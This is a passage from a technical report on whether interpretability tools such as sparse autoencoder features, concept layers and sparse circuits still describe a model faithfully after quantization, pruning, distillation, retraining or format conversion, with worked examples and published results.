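The overlap is the number of features that failed after both rounding and pruning, divided by the number that failed after at least one. If the two kinds of damage were unrelated, it would be about 0.37 for Gemma and 0.24 for Pythia. Gemma's 0.79 is about as high as it could be, given that pruning damaged more features overall, so almost every Gemma feature that failed after rounding also failed after pruning. About 94% of the Pythia features that failed after rounding also failed after pruning. The rank correlation means that the order of features from least to most damaged is nearly the same for both methods.

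A tester who knows which features are fragile under quantization therefore has a good idea of which ones to watch under pruning. Simple pruning also looks less worthwhile than quantization. Rounding weights from 16 bits to 6 saves more than 60% of their memory, while removing 16% of them saves at most 16%, and on Gemma the pruning damaged more features. The Gemma result calls for caution because the original model already predicted text badly in Duan's setup. Wanda, or pruning followed by retraining, might also do better than simple pruning.

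### How a good average can hide lost features

Gupte and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion after removing half of the weights of GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B with Wanda. They tested whether the original models' SAEs could still describe the pruned copies, and compared them with SAEs trained on the copies. They also tried pruning the original SAE itself. These are the results for the main internal state at layer 12 of Gemma:

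| | Original SAE | Original SAE with 25% of its weights pruned | SAE trained on the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variation explained | 0.867 | 0.867 | 0.883 |
| Cosine similarity to the true state | 0.918 | 0.918 | 0.938 |
| Prediction loss using the rebuilt state (3.125 without an SAE) | 3.234 | 3.219 | 3.297 |

The new SAE rebuilt the states slightly more accurately, but the two older ones interfered less with the copy's predictions. Gupte and colleagues conclude that retraining an SAE for every pruned copy may be unnecessary.

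Duan, by contrast, found that most of Gemma's features failed after much lighter pruning. Wanda's gentler choice of weights to prune may explain some of the difference, but the studies also measured different things. Gupte and colleagues mostly averaged over whole states, while Duan followed each feature separately.

An average of this kind depends on squared values, so strong features influence it far more than weak ones. Suppose ten features are active in a state, one with strength 10 and nine with strength 1, all pointing in unrelated directions. Their squares add up to 100 + 9 = 109. If pruning destroys the nine weak features, the reconstruction still looks good, because the strong one accounts for 100/109 of that total, or 92%.

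An SAE can evidently rebuild a model's states quite well even after pruning has ruined the model. In an extreme case, Borobia and colleagues applied Google's SAE for Gemma 3 1B to a copy from which Wanda had removed half the weights. The copy's perplexity was 34,020, so it could no longer predict text. Yet the SAE left only 2.4% of the variation in the copy's states unexplained, compared with 1.1% in the original.

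### Refitting the tool that reads the copy

Training a new SAE on the copy makes the copy harder to compare with the original model. SAEs trained on the same model from different starting points share few features, so someone would have to name the new features from scratch, and many would have no counterpart in the old set. The original SAE is better for finding what changed, though a new one may be better for studying the copy by itself.

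Concept heads are easier to refit because labels tie each output to a name. In Steerling, refitting only the known head would not change the text, since the residual absorbs any difference. A deployer without the labels could train the copy's head to reproduce the original's activations on the same passages, but this could hide a real change. Suppose the pruned copy now writes "olive" because of an earlier sentence about an election. A head trained to reproduce the original's output might still give "Mediterranean cuisine", an explanation that closely matches the original's but is false for the copy. Training on labelled text is safer because the head learns to identify what the passage contains, but a tester still has to check that the copy uses that information.

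In a strict concept layer, refitting the head changes the output too, so the deployer would have to repeat the ordinary tests of accuracy.

### Why pruning a finished model doesn't make it readable

Pruning did not make a vision network more transparent in one study, although a model with fewer connections might seem easier to follow. Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, pruned the image classifier ResNet-50 and counted the units that responded to recognizable things. The count never rose, and it stayed the same until they had removed so many weights that accuracy began to fall.

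In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) examined whole decisions instead of single units. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights from copies of DeiT-III, a vision transformer, then retrained the copies to recover accuracy. For each of 100 kinds of object, Zhang searched for a small circuit, a set of units that could reproduce the model's decision about that object while every other unit was held at its average value. The circuits contained 15.0% of the units in the original model and 15.8% in both copies retrained on labels. The circuits in the pruned copies contained many fewer weights, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the model.

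Zhang suggests that sparse training can organize a computation around the limit on connections, whereas pruning removes weights from a computation that is already organized. The experiment doesn't prove this, since Zhang didn't train the same vision model with sparse weights from the start. But it does show that fewer weights don't always mean simpler decisions.

Zhang also retrained an unpruned copy as a control. Retraining alone changed most measures of neurons, SAE features and heat maps at least as much as 70% pruning did. Developers retrain many pruned models before release, so a tester who compares a pruned model only with the original could easily blame pruning for changes that retraining caused.

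Pruning harms a decision mainly by removing weights from the circuit behind it. In a version pruned by 70% without retraining, accuracy on American alligators fell from 92% to 48%. When Zhang restored only the removed weights inside the alligator circuit, accuracy returned to 92%. Across all 100 objects, restoring the removed weights in each object's circuit undid 93% of the damage from Wanda, measured by the probability of the right answer. Restoring the same number of weights elsewhere undid at most 42%. Someone who knows which circuit an important explanation describes could therefore try leaving that circuit's weights unpruned.

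A different method can add useful sparsity after training. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximate a weight matrix W as the product of two sparse matrices, A and B. This puts a new set of units between the inputs and the outputs, and each unit reads from only a few inputs and writes to only a few outputs. In models up to Qwen3.5-27B, the resulting circuits needed fewer connections than those from rival methods that changed the model's predictions about as little.

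A and B only approximate the original matrix, so they are a post-hoc explanation if people keep running that matrix. If people run the factored version instead, the sparse parts do the calculation. Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices in GPT-2 Small this way, after training the nonzero values to limit the accumulated error. They borrowed the factorization from research on compression, so a compressed copy could in principle be easier to read than its original.

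### What makes trained-in sparsity readable

Each neuron in a weight-sparse model has only a few connections, so the model is less likely to spread one concept over many units. In the circuit that closes a string with the right quotation mark, the four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. A researcher can inspect the other 32 to see what else those components do.

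Gao and colleagues also used a circuit to predict a mistake. When the model closes a list in Python, it should write one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another. The circuit detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the text so far, and writes two closing brackets if the average is above a threshold. A very long list should dilute the average and make the model write one bracket where it needs two. The full model does make this mistake, which is good evidence that the circuit describes what the model computes.

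*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* similarly tests single weights. The researchers remove one weight, find the places in a text where the model's predictions change, and ask a language model to write a rule describing those places. They then restore the weight only where the rule applies. The weight passes if this recovers at least 75% of the lost performance and restoring it everywhere else recovers at most 25%. In OpenAI's model, 15% of the nonzero weights passed reliably on new text. In a second sparse model the share was 9.6%, compared with 1.5% in its dense counterpart. Most nonzero weights therefore lack a short description even in the sparse models, though the rules could refer only to nearby words and may have missed more complex roles.

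To find a circuit, researchers temporarily remove every unit that a task doesn't seem to need, which they also call pruning. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduced the finding that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, but showed that this search can produce misleading ones. The search found a 30-unit circuit even for a nonsense task, writing "is" after male names and "when" after female ones. In another circuit, a unit responded to female names, but in the full model it responded to male names. Drori attributes these problems to the search method and draws no conclusion about sparse training.

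### What quantization does to exact zeros

In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a member of the OpenAI team explains that weights of exactly zero guarantee that a weight-sparse model has no interference weights, which are small stray connections between unrelated features. Some quantization formats can break this guarantee by making zero weights nonzero.

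A symmetric format stores each weight as a whole number of steps, so zero steps still means zero. Other formats also store a minimum for each block of weights and count up from there:

symmetric: weight = q × step

with a minimum: weight = q × step + minimum

A block of 32 weights might contain one weight of −0.32, one of 0.43 and 30 zeros. With 4 bits and a stored minimum, 16 levels cover the range from −0.32 to 0.43, so the step is 0.75/15 = 0.05. No level falls on zero, and the nearest are −0.02 and 0.03.

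| Original weight | 4 bits with a minimum | 4 bits, symmetric |
|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.31 |
| 0 | −0.02 | 0 |

The format with a minimum stores the two real connections more accurately but turns the 30 missing ones into weights of −0.02. When the inputs are positive, these errors can't cancel out as ordinary rounding errors do, because they all have the same sign. If a quarter of those inputs are active with a value of 1, the false connections add about −0.15 to the output, roughly a third the size of the largest real connection's contribution.

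GGUF files commonly use both kinds of format. *Tensor Encoding Schemes*, a reference page on llama.cpp's formats, gives the formulas for Q4_0 and Q4_1. C-Kernel-Engine lists Q5_0 and Q8_0 as symmetric, and *Explanation of the new k-quant methods* describes the newer K formats.

| GGUF format | What it stores for each block | An exact zero |
|---|---|---|
| Q4_0, Q5_0, Q8_0 | Scale | Stays zero |
| Q3_K, Q6_K | Scale | Stays zero |
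| Q4_1 | Scale and minimum | May shift |
| Q2_K, Q4_K, Q5_K | Scale and minimum | May shift |

The popular Q4_K_M setting uses Q4_K for most of a model, so it may shift zeros. Ordinary models usually produce slightly worse text with the older Q4_0, but it would be the safer choice for a weight-sparse model.

The damage also depends on where the zeros are. Suppose one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, as in OpenAI's sparsest models, and the nonzero weights are scattered at random. About 97% of 32-weight blocks then contain only zeros, which should remain zero because these blocks have no range to divide. Zeros also survive in a block whose only nonzero weight is positive, since its minimum is zero. About 1.6% of blocks contain a negative weight. If every zero in those blocks shifted, the copy would have about 15 false connections for each real one. The list of nonzero weights would no longer be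 short, though most of the false connections would be tiny, because in a block with a single negative weight the highest level differs from zero only because the stored scale and minimum are rounded.

A symmetric format should preserve the same model very well. Nearly every nonempty block would contain only one nonzero weight, and because that weight sets the step size, it would stay almost unchanged even at 4 bits. These are rough estimates, since real sparse models don't scatter their weights at random, but they suggest that the choice of format could matter more than the number of bits.

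People may have little reason to compress such a model in these ways. Magnitude pruning to 50% sparsity would change nothing, because the smallest half of the weights are already zero. Storing only the nonzero weights, with 16 bits for each value and 32 for its position, takes an average of about 0.05 bits per weight, counting the zeros, compared with 4.5 for Q4_K. The main obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability.

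As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of whether a weight-sparse model's circuits survive compression. OpenAI has released the weights, circuits and code, so the test is feasible. The simplest check is to count the weights that were zero in the original but aren't in the compressed copy. A tester could then try the long lists that make the original's bracket circuit fail, and see whether the copy starts to fail at about the same length. That circuit compares an average with a threshold, so rounding may disrupt it sooner than the quotation-mark circuit, which depends only on whether a signal is positive or negative.

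A tester who extracts new circuits from the copy would also have to repeat the search on the original, to learn how much the circuits vary without any change to the model. When Drori repeated the search 100 times on one model, the resulting circuits behaved differently on new sentences, and many failed where the full model usually succeeded.

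## Distillation and retraining: whether the new model inherits the explanation

A quantized or pruned copy keeps the original's layout, but a distilled student has new weights, usually fewer of them. Even if the student reproduces all of its teacher's outputs, it may compute them differently.

Suppose a teacher model grades arthritis by adding a score for bone spurs to a score for joint narrowing, and the two scores are equal in every x-ray in the distillation set. A student that ignores narrowing and doubles the bone spur score would match the teacher on those x-rays. But if a new patient has a narrowing score of 3 and no bone spurs, the teacher gives 3 and the student gives 0. Real data are less tidy, but signs of the same disease tend to occur together, so several rules can fit the same outputs.

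### What the training loss has to include

The standard distillation loss compares the two models' output probabilities after softening them with a number T, called the temperature. Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, give it in this form, where zᵢ is a model's raw score for output i:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

output loss = Σᵢ pᵢ(teacher) × log( pᵢ(teacher) / pᵢ(student) )

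If the teacher gives three words probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at T = 1, raising T to 2 changes them to about 47%, 33% and 19%, so the student learns more from the less likely words. The loss is zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's, regardless of how either model computed them.

To carry a concept explanation over, the developer has to give the student a concept layer and add a second term to the loss:

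total loss = output loss + λ × concept loss

Here λ sets the weight of the concept loss. The simplest concept loss is the average squared difference between the teacher's and the student's concept activations on the same text. This isn't enough in a model with a residual, because the student could activate "Mediterranean cuisine" exactly as strongly as the teacher but learn a much smaller embedding for it. The concept might then add 0.1 points to the score for "olive" instead of 2, with the residual supplying the rest. It is better to match how much each concept and the residual contribute to the score. If the model has no concept layer, a developer can match attributions instead, as *Attribution Preservation in Network Compression for Reliable Network Interpretation* did with heat maps in 2020.

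A developer who wants a transparent student has three main choices:

| Choice | What the developer needs | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate outputs only | The teacher's output probabilities or text | The student has no explanation, or one unrelated to the teacher's |
| Imitate outputs and concepts | The teacher's weights, and a concept layer in the student | The student copies the teacher's mistakes about concepts |
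| Retrain with the original interpretability losses | Concept labels and a training program | The new model may use the concepts differently |

Imitating outputs is especially risky when the explanation is part of the output, as with the attribution lines that Zhou and colleagues trained a model to write. A student would learn to write these lines too, but from examples that describe what influenced the teacher. The student might ignore a user's suggestion that had swayed the teacher and still name it as an influence.

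### What a student inherits from outputs alone

Haskins and Adams compared the circuits of two ordinary language models, GPT-2 (124 million weights) and its distilled student DistilGPT2 (82 million). The models continued a number sequence spread over short sentences, such as "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2." The researchers disabled important attention heads and measured how much of the correct number's lead over a wrong one disappeared.

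| Role of the head | Lead lost in the teacher | Lead lost in the student |
|---|---|---|
| Detects repeated elements | 28% | No such head found |
| Detects the numbers | 33% | 88% |
| Moves the numbers to the end of the text | 42% | 73% |
| Finds the last number, to compute the next | 35% | 78% |

The student kept three of the four roles but depended much more heavily on a single head for each. One of its later components also did the work of two components in the teacher. A general description of the teacher's method would therefore fit the student fairly well, but an explanation naming particular components would not.

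Comparing circuits by hand takes a long time, so Haskins and Adams also devised an automatic score. They pair each component of the teacher with the most similar one in the student and calculate:

alignment = average of S × (1 − |I_T − I_S|)

S is the similarity of the pair's activity, and I_T and I_S are each component's importance to its own model, on a scale from 0 to 1. On the number task, GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 had an alignment of 0.95, although their average leads for the correct answer differed by 2.20. For Google's BERT and its student DistilBERT, the leads differed by only 0.88, but alignment was lower, at 0.89. The researchers conclude that a small gap in performance is not a reliable sign of similar computation.

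The conclusion is reasonable, but this comparison supports it only weakly. The correct answer's average lead was just 0.71 in BERT and −0.17 in DistilBERT, so DistilBERT tended to score the wrong answer higher. The gap between the models was small mainly because neither did the task well. The alignment score is also hard to interpret, because GPT-2 and DistilBERT, which are not teacher and student, still scored 0.77, while the actual teacher-student pairs scored between 0.84 and 0.98 across all the tasks.

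Earlier research had similar results. According to Haskins and Adams, Wu and colleagues found in 2024 that standard distillation often leads students to rely on simple, spurious cues instead of the teacher's reasoning. A 2018 method, which trains the student to match how the teacher's outputs respond to small changes in the input, reduced the problem but did not guarantee that the reasoning carried over.

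### Training the student on the teacher's internals

The effect of adding an internal term is clearest in an experiment by Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025), in *Circuit Distillation*. Their teacher was an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model, and the task was to remember which object was in which box. Earlier research had already identified the attention heads responsible. Wadhwa and colleagues paired each relevant head in a smaller student with a teacher head whose removal had a similar effect on accuracy, then trained the student with this loss:

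total loss = task loss + λ × Σ (1 − CKA)

The task loss rewards giving the teacher's answers. CKA, or centered kernel alignment, measures whether two heads treat the same prompts as similar to each other. It ranges from 0 to 1 and can compare heads of different sizes. These are the results for the 1-billion-weight student:

| | Before distillation | Outputs only | Outputs and paired heads |
|---|---|---|---|
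| CKA between paired heads | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Attention on the correct object | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Rank correlation between the heads' importance in teacher and student | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.55 |

The rise in CKA is unsurprising, since the loss rewarded it directly. The other two rows are better evidence because the loss included neither measure. Imitating outputs alone made the student's computation only slightly more like the teacher's, though it raised accuracy from 0.68 to 0.75 when the team trained the whole student. With the extra term, accuracy reached 0.77.

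When the team paired the heads at random, accuracy fell to 0.58, below that of the untrained student. The benefit therefore depends on knowing which parts correspond. In a concept layer, known concepts can be matched by name, since "state elections" in the teacher should correspond to "state elections" in the student. Unknown concepts have no names, so a developer would have to pair them by their behavior, as Wadhwa and colleagues did with heads, or copy the teacher's numbering and train the student to keep it.

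The method requires a teacher with available weights and a known circuit for the task, and a student that can already do the task to some extent. Wadhwa and colleagues tested it on only two tasks, and they recommend standard distillation for anyone who wants a generally capable small model.

### Keeping concepts stable through repeated retraining

A developer can also use distillation to stop a model from drifting away from its own earlier version. Javadi, Oikarinen and colleagues (2026), in *CI-CBM*, did this with image classifiers that have a concept layer. Their classifiers learn new classes in phases, without access to the old images, and each phase adds concepts and retrains the existing ones. Before each phase, the team runs the current model on the new images and saves its concept activations. The loss then has two parts:

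loss = −Σ sim(concept i now, reference scores for concept i) − β × Σ sim(concept i now, concept i before this phase)

Here sim measures whether two sets of activations rise and fall on the same images. The reference scores come from a separate model that rates how well an image fits a phrase, so nobody has to label the images by hand. The second part covers only the old concepts, and β sets its weight.

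To test whether each concept unit still matched its name, the team compared its activations on test images with the ratings that another such model, CLIP, gave to every concept name. A unit passed if its own name was among the five best matches. On a 100-class subset of the ImageNet photographs, there were 979 names to choose from:

| Phases of new classes | Accuracy without the distillation term | Accuracy with it | Units matching their names without it | Units matching with it |
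|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.5% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 80.6% |
| 10 | 64.9% | 66.2% | 41.6% | 74.9% |
| 20 | 66.1% | 66.9% | 23.6% | 57.7% |

After 20 phases without the distillation term, more than three-quarters of the units no longer matched their names, but accuracy fell by less than one point. Checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the damage.

This is probably because the final layer also retrains in every phase and can adapt to whatever the concept units now detect. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) show an extreme case by giving a model random strings of letters as its "concepts". The model still classified more than 85% of images correctly across 100 classes. As in many recent concept models, its concept layer and final classifier were both linear, so together they amounted to a single linear classifier. CI-CBM has the same two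 linear steps, although its final layer uses only a small share of the possible connections.

Even with the distillation term, the match fell from 80.6% with 5 phases to 57.7% with 20, possibly because each phase trains the model to imitate the one from the phase before, so small errors can accumulate. A developer who plans many updates could save the first release and compare every later version with it. CI-CBM may be an easy case, because the network below its concept layer stays frozen after the first phase. Fine-tuning a language model usually changes that part of the network too.

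### When the teacher is opaque

Distillation can also run from an opaque model to a transparent one. Tapli and colleagues used this to make concept models more accurate. Their teacher classified images directly from an image network's output, without using concepts. On 100 ImageNet classes, distillation raised the concept model's accuracy from 82.3% to 85.5%, compared with 91.3% for the teacher. On photographs of 365 kinds of place, accuracy rose from 33.6% to 35.4%, still far below the teacher's 47.3%.

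Tapli and colleagues trained the concept layer first and used the teacher only for the final classifier, so the teacher influenced how much weight each concept received but not what the concept units detected. This protects the concept names better than training everything at once, but they warn that distilled models still need testing for concept leakage. When they added a nonlinear step to the concept layer so that the model could no longer ignore its concepts, accuracy with random strings as concepts fell by about 25 points. It was still around 60%, compared with 1% for guessing, so the meaningless concepts evidently carried a lot of information about the classes.

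Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *ANYBOTTLE*, use the teacher to choose the concepts as well. They start with a large pool of SAE features and build a small concept model in rounds. In each round, they find the examples on which the concept model differs most from the teacher, then the parts of those examples that the teacher relies on and the concept model does not. They then add the feature active in those parts that best accounts for the remaining difference. Across six image datasets, the finished models used an average of 145 concepts and came within 0.4 percentage points of the teacher's accuracy.

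This procedure selects concepts that agree with the teacher, whether or not they are medically or scientifically sound. As Stammer and colleagues point out, if the teacher relies on a shortcut, the concept model will reproduce it. Suppose a teacher identifies skin cancer partly from the rulers that doctors place beside suspicious moles. The procedure would detect that the teacher relies on the ruler and the concept model does not, and would add a ruler concept. The explanation would be faithful, since the concept model does use the ruler, but the diagnosis would be no more trustworthy than before. A reviewer could, however, find the ruler in a list of 145 concepts and remove it.

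A poor teacher can also lead to a poor choice of concepts. On sentences from medical abstracts, one teacher did only slightly better than chance. The concept model reached 43.8%, while a simple classifier with access to the full feature pool reached 70.9%.

The concept model's explanations apply only to the concept model. If a hospital trains one but still makes decisions with the opaque teacher, it has a post-hoc explanation of the teacher, and the two models may reach their answers differently.

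### Steerling's three training stages

The best documented case of retraining a transparent language model comes from Steerling's own development. Guide Labs first trained it on 1.2 trillion tokens, then on another 150 billion with more mathematics and code, and finally on example conversations to make it follow instructions. It used interpretability losses in all three stages. Besides the concept and independence losses, these included a reconstruction loss, which trains the unknown concepts to represent whatever the correctly labelled concepts leave out of the internal state. In the last stage, all of these losses had the same weight as text prediction. Madsen and colleagues report these measurements:

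| | After the first stage | After the second stage | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Known concept alignment, from 1 to 5 (higher is better) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Concept independence loss (lower is better) | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |

The first two rows are encouraging. The concepts' share of the scores grew with each stage, and the words that each known concept promotes fit its name slightly better. But the interpretability losses may not explain all of the improvement. In the second stage, Guide Labs also raised, from 10% to 30%, the rate at which it randomly dropped parts of the residual during training, which pushes the model to rely more on its concepts. Madsen and colleagues give no results for a matching run without the interpretability losses.

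The independence loss fell in the second stage and then nearly doubled after instruction training. Madsen and colleagues write that it "does decrease" after instruction training, but their figures show a rise, and they interpret the change as more overlap between known and unknown concepts. This overlap makes explanations harder to use. An explanation might attribute 1 point to "state elections" and 1 point to an unknown concept that carries much the same information. Removing "state elections" would lower the score by exactly 1, but the model would still be using information about elections. The higher concept contribution doesn't rule this out, because it counts known and unknown concepts together.

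Part of the rise could also come from larger values of k̂, the known concepts' total. The independence loss grows with the square of k̂, so making every value of k̂ 36% larger would raise the loss from 1.546 to about 2.86 without making the two groups any more closely related. CKA, the measure Wadhwa and colleagues used, is essentially the same quantity normalized for scale. Calculating it for each stage would show whether the overlap really increased.

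Guide Labs had seen a similar problem before, when the independence loss climbed to a peak of around 2.7 in the last third of the first stage. The company blamed this partly on masking too much of the text and partly on replacing the model's own concept activations with correct labels less often. In the second stage, it added a penalty for overlap between the known concepts and the residual. That penalty stayed on during instruction training, yet the loss rose above its earlier peak, so keeping a loss in training does not ensure that the property it measures will survive. Madsen and colleagues hypothesize that the concepts in an answer may differ more from those in the question than the concepts in neighboring passages of ordinary text differ from each other, which could make the answer's concepts harder to predict.

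Steering needs to be tested separately after retraining. The model was trained on concept edits in short phases early in the second stage, and by the end of that stage its average rating for expressing the chosen concept had risen from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2. Guide Labs left the steering losses out of instruction training, so the figures in the table don't show whether the final model responds to edits as well as it did before instruction training.

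### Fine-tuning without the original losses

Most people who fine-tune a released model train it only to predict text. In Steerling, this would not protect the explanation's accuracy. With the full residual in place, the concept terms cancel out of the prediction, so the text loss does not update the concept heads. The layers below them still learn to produce different internal states, so the heads' output may gradually become less accurate. If the fine-tuner randomly drops the residual, as Guide Labs did, text prediction does depend on the concepts, but training on text alone then encourages concept leakage.

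Guide Labs switched off the concept, reconstruction and independence losses during the phases of training on concept edits, but those phases made up only about 1% of the second stage, and the losses were on for the rest. This is weak evidence about how a long fine-tuning run without those losses would turn out. The closest available evidence is CI-CBM's results without the distillation term, where most of the concept units lost their meaning after enough retraining.

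Steerling's published weights and the software for running it are not enough to repeat Guide Labs' procedure. The conversations for instruction training came from a public dataset, but Guide Labs labelled them with its own annotation model. The procedure also requires a training program that applies all the losses together.

CI-CBM suggests a partial substitute. Before fine-tuning, a developer could run the original Steerling on the new training text and save its activations for known concepts. A loss added during fine-tuning would then keep the new model's activations close to the saved ones. This needs no labels, but it copies any mistakes the original makes about concepts. Like refitting the head of a pruned copy, it could also hide a real change in how the model reaches its outputs. Labeling even a modest sample of the new text would help the developer check whether a concept was preserved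 or only imitated.

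## Format conversion and re-implementation: what gets left out

Format conversion can remove a part of a model entirely, whereas quantization and pruning alter the weights but usually leave the main parts in place. The parts most at risk are those that the generated text doesn't depend on. Steerling's concept heads are among them, because the residual makes up for anything they don't supply.

### How a converter works

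When DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights, Szymczyk, in *llama : Add support for DeepSeek V3*, extended the script that llama.cpp already had for converting DeepSeek-V2 to GGUF. The script works in five steps:

1. It reads the name of the architecture from the model's settings and selects the matching conversion code.
2. It gives each array of weights the name that llama.cpp expects. For example, `model.layers.5.mlp.gate.e_score_correction` becomes `blk.5.exp_probs_b`.
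3. It records settings that the weights alone don't reveal, such as which function turns raw scores into activations.
4. It identifies the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, by comparing a short fingerprint of it with a list of known ones.
5. It packs the weights into the new file, often rounding them on the way.

Szymczyk also had to change llama.cpp itself, since a GGUF file doesn't contain the instructions for the calculation. Much of DeepSeek-V3 consists of small networks called experts, only a few of which work on each token. llama.cpp scored experts with softmax, which makes all the scores add up to 1. DeepSeek-V3 uses a sigmoid, which converts each score separately:

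| Raw score | Softmax | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.50 |

Sigmoid and softmax put the scores in the same order but give them different sizes. Steerling's known head uses a sigmoid. If a port used softmax by mistake, the activations of all 33,732 known concepts would have to add up to 1, so most contributions would shrink. The top concepts would still appear in the right order, and the residual would keep the text unchanged.

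Missing settings carry a similar risk. Older DeepSeek files have no entry for the scoring function, so the new code defaults to softmax, which is correct for them. But if a converted Steerling file had no entry for the limit of 32 known concepts, a program might use every known concept.

Other formats keep the instructions in different places:

| Format | Where the steps of the calculation are | Effect on a concept layer |
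|---|---|---|
| GGUF | In llama.cpp | Someone has to add the layer to the program |
| ONNX | In the file, as a graph of standard operations | The layer can travel with the file, but users see only the values that the exporter lists as outputs |
| MLX | In code written for Apple's MLX library | Someone has to write the layer again |
| Transformers | In the library, or in code published with the model | The layer works if the user runs the publisher's code |

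If someone exports a model to ONNX and lists only the token scores as outputs, the resulting file could calculate every concept activation and then discard it. MLX Community, a group that shares models for Apple computers, documents a single command that can convert a model to MLX, quantize it and upload the result. But the command works only if someone has already written the model's architecture for MLX, and it copies only the parts that person chose to include.

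### A layer that two programs left out

DeepSeek-V3 came with an extra layer for multi-token prediction (MTP), which predicts tokens beyond the next one. AMD's *Efficient LLM Serving with MTP* explains that DeepSeek introduced it to improve training, but it can also speed up generation. The extra layer drafts the next few tokens, and the main model checks them together and keeps those it accepts. The model can still generate text without the layer, but it does so more slowly.

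Szymczyk's converter left the MTP layer out of the GGUF file. The main layers are numbered 0 to 60 and the MTP layer is 61, so the script discards any weights with a layer number of 61 or more.

The Transformers library didn't load the weights for the multi-token prediction layer, although they were in the downloaded file. Transformers normally warns users about weights that its code has no place for, but developers can list names for it to ignore. According to *Add Multi-Token Prediction (MTP) inference support*, a Transformers commit written to make the layer usable, such a list had "previously hidden" it. A tool that loaded the model this way and then saved a quantized copy would have dropped the layer without warning the user.

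The commit includes a test which checks that the main model's output stays the same when the MTP layer is added. A drafting layer should meet this requirement, but it means you can't tell whether the layer is there by comparing the main model's outputs.

More than a year after the first converter, *llama + spec* (am17an, 2026) proposed code for running MTP layers in llama.cpp. On nine test prompts, the code cut the total time for an 8-bit Qwen3.6 model from 201 seconds to 84. The finished version became part of llama.cpp in May 2026.

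Many existing GGUF files still lacked the layers. One user planned to copy them from am17an's 8-bit file into another publisher's 4-bit file. Another had copied them into an "uncensored" version of the model, where generation slowed from about 26 to 24 tokens per second. A poor match between the layers and the model does little harm here because the main model checks every draft. The share of drafts it accepts also shows how good the match is.

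Nothing checks a concept head in this way. If someone transplanted Steerling's original heads into a retrained copy, the heads would produce a full list of named concepts whether or not they could still read the copy's internal states.

Users also had a reason to want the MTP layers back, since their models were slower without them. A Steerling port without concept heads would be slightly smaller and faster than the original, so people who want only the text would have no reason to complain. Madsen and colleagues put the concept module at 4% of the model's weights, which is roughly 0.7 GB at 16 bits.

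### Weights that are present but not in use

Finding the concept heads in a converted file doesn't show that the program uses them. According to a comment in its code, llama.cpp loads one array of weights for the older T5 model but never uses it. While am17an's code was still a draft, a tester on Windows found four files that crashed the program whenever it tried to load their MTP layer, though the same files loaded normally with MTP switched off. At least one of them worked on Linux.

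People can also wrongly take a converted file as proof that the software supports a model. In a discussion led by ngxson (2026), a llama.cpp contributor, one participant said llama.cpp had never supported DeepSeek-V3.2's sparse attention, which reads only selected earlier tokens. ngxson thought the model was already supported and pointed to a GGUF copy, but wasn't sure how the model's attention differed from the older kind. If llama.cpp ran that copy with the older attention, the model could read tokens that the original would skip, and an explanation of which earlier words mattered could change.

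A converted model that fails to load is safer than one that loads with parts missing, since users find out about the problem immediately. For example, teamblobfish's *DeepSeek V4 Pro GGUF* warns that its files need a modified version of llama.cpp because the main version lacks several parts of the architecture.

Some missing weights can be rebuilt from the weights that remain. After a change in llama.cpp, new DeepSeek files lacked an array that a related program used for fast processing. ikawrakow, who maintains that program, made it rebuild the array at load time from other arrays that hold the same information. Nobody could rebuild Steerling's known head this way, since the rest of the network doesn't contain its weights.

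Publishers often put optional parts in a separate file. *Ornstein3.8 27B GGUF* offers a 16.8 GB file for text and a 931 MB file that users also need for images. drluoto's *Qwen3.8 Flash Next MTP GGUF* supplies an MTP layer by itself. A publisher could do the same with Steerling's concept module, though some users would download only the main file. Noctalin's *Ornith 1.0 9B oQ8 fp16* labels an MLX copy "text-only", and an equally clear label would help users of a Steerling copy without concept heads.

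Careful publishers check their files, but these checks can miss a component that was left out. Baekpica, in *Inkling-Small*, compares the name, shape, type and size of every array with a plan and samples the rounding error, but warns that this doesn't establish whether the model writes well or whether any program can run it. Such an audit would catch a missing concept head only if the plan included one.

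### What a port of Steerling would have to carry

Guide Labs' public release is itself incomplete. Guide Labs announced all three kinds of explanation, but the software released with the model doesn't support tracing to training data. The table lists what a port needs for each kind of explanation:

| What the user wants | What the port must include | Guide Labs' public release |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The main network, the tokenizer, attention in blocks of 64 tokens, and the procedure for filling in masks | Included |
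| Concept contributions | Both heads, their embeddings, the limits of 32 and 128 concepts, and a way to read the activations | Included |
| Concept names | A table linking each concept's number to its description | Mentioned at first, then promised for later |
| Input attribution | The mask token's embedding, gradients, and a way to feed in mixtures of embeddings | Weights included, but the listed notebooks cover only concepts |
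| Training passages | The network that translates internal states, the search index, and the passages | Not supported |

Concept names are easy to lose because they aren't part of the model's weights. In the first version of the package, Guide Labs directed users to a separate spreadsheet of concept descriptions. In version 0.1.2, it replaced the reference to the spreadsheet with a promise of a guide in the coming weeks, and it was still promising one in a later version of the project's page.

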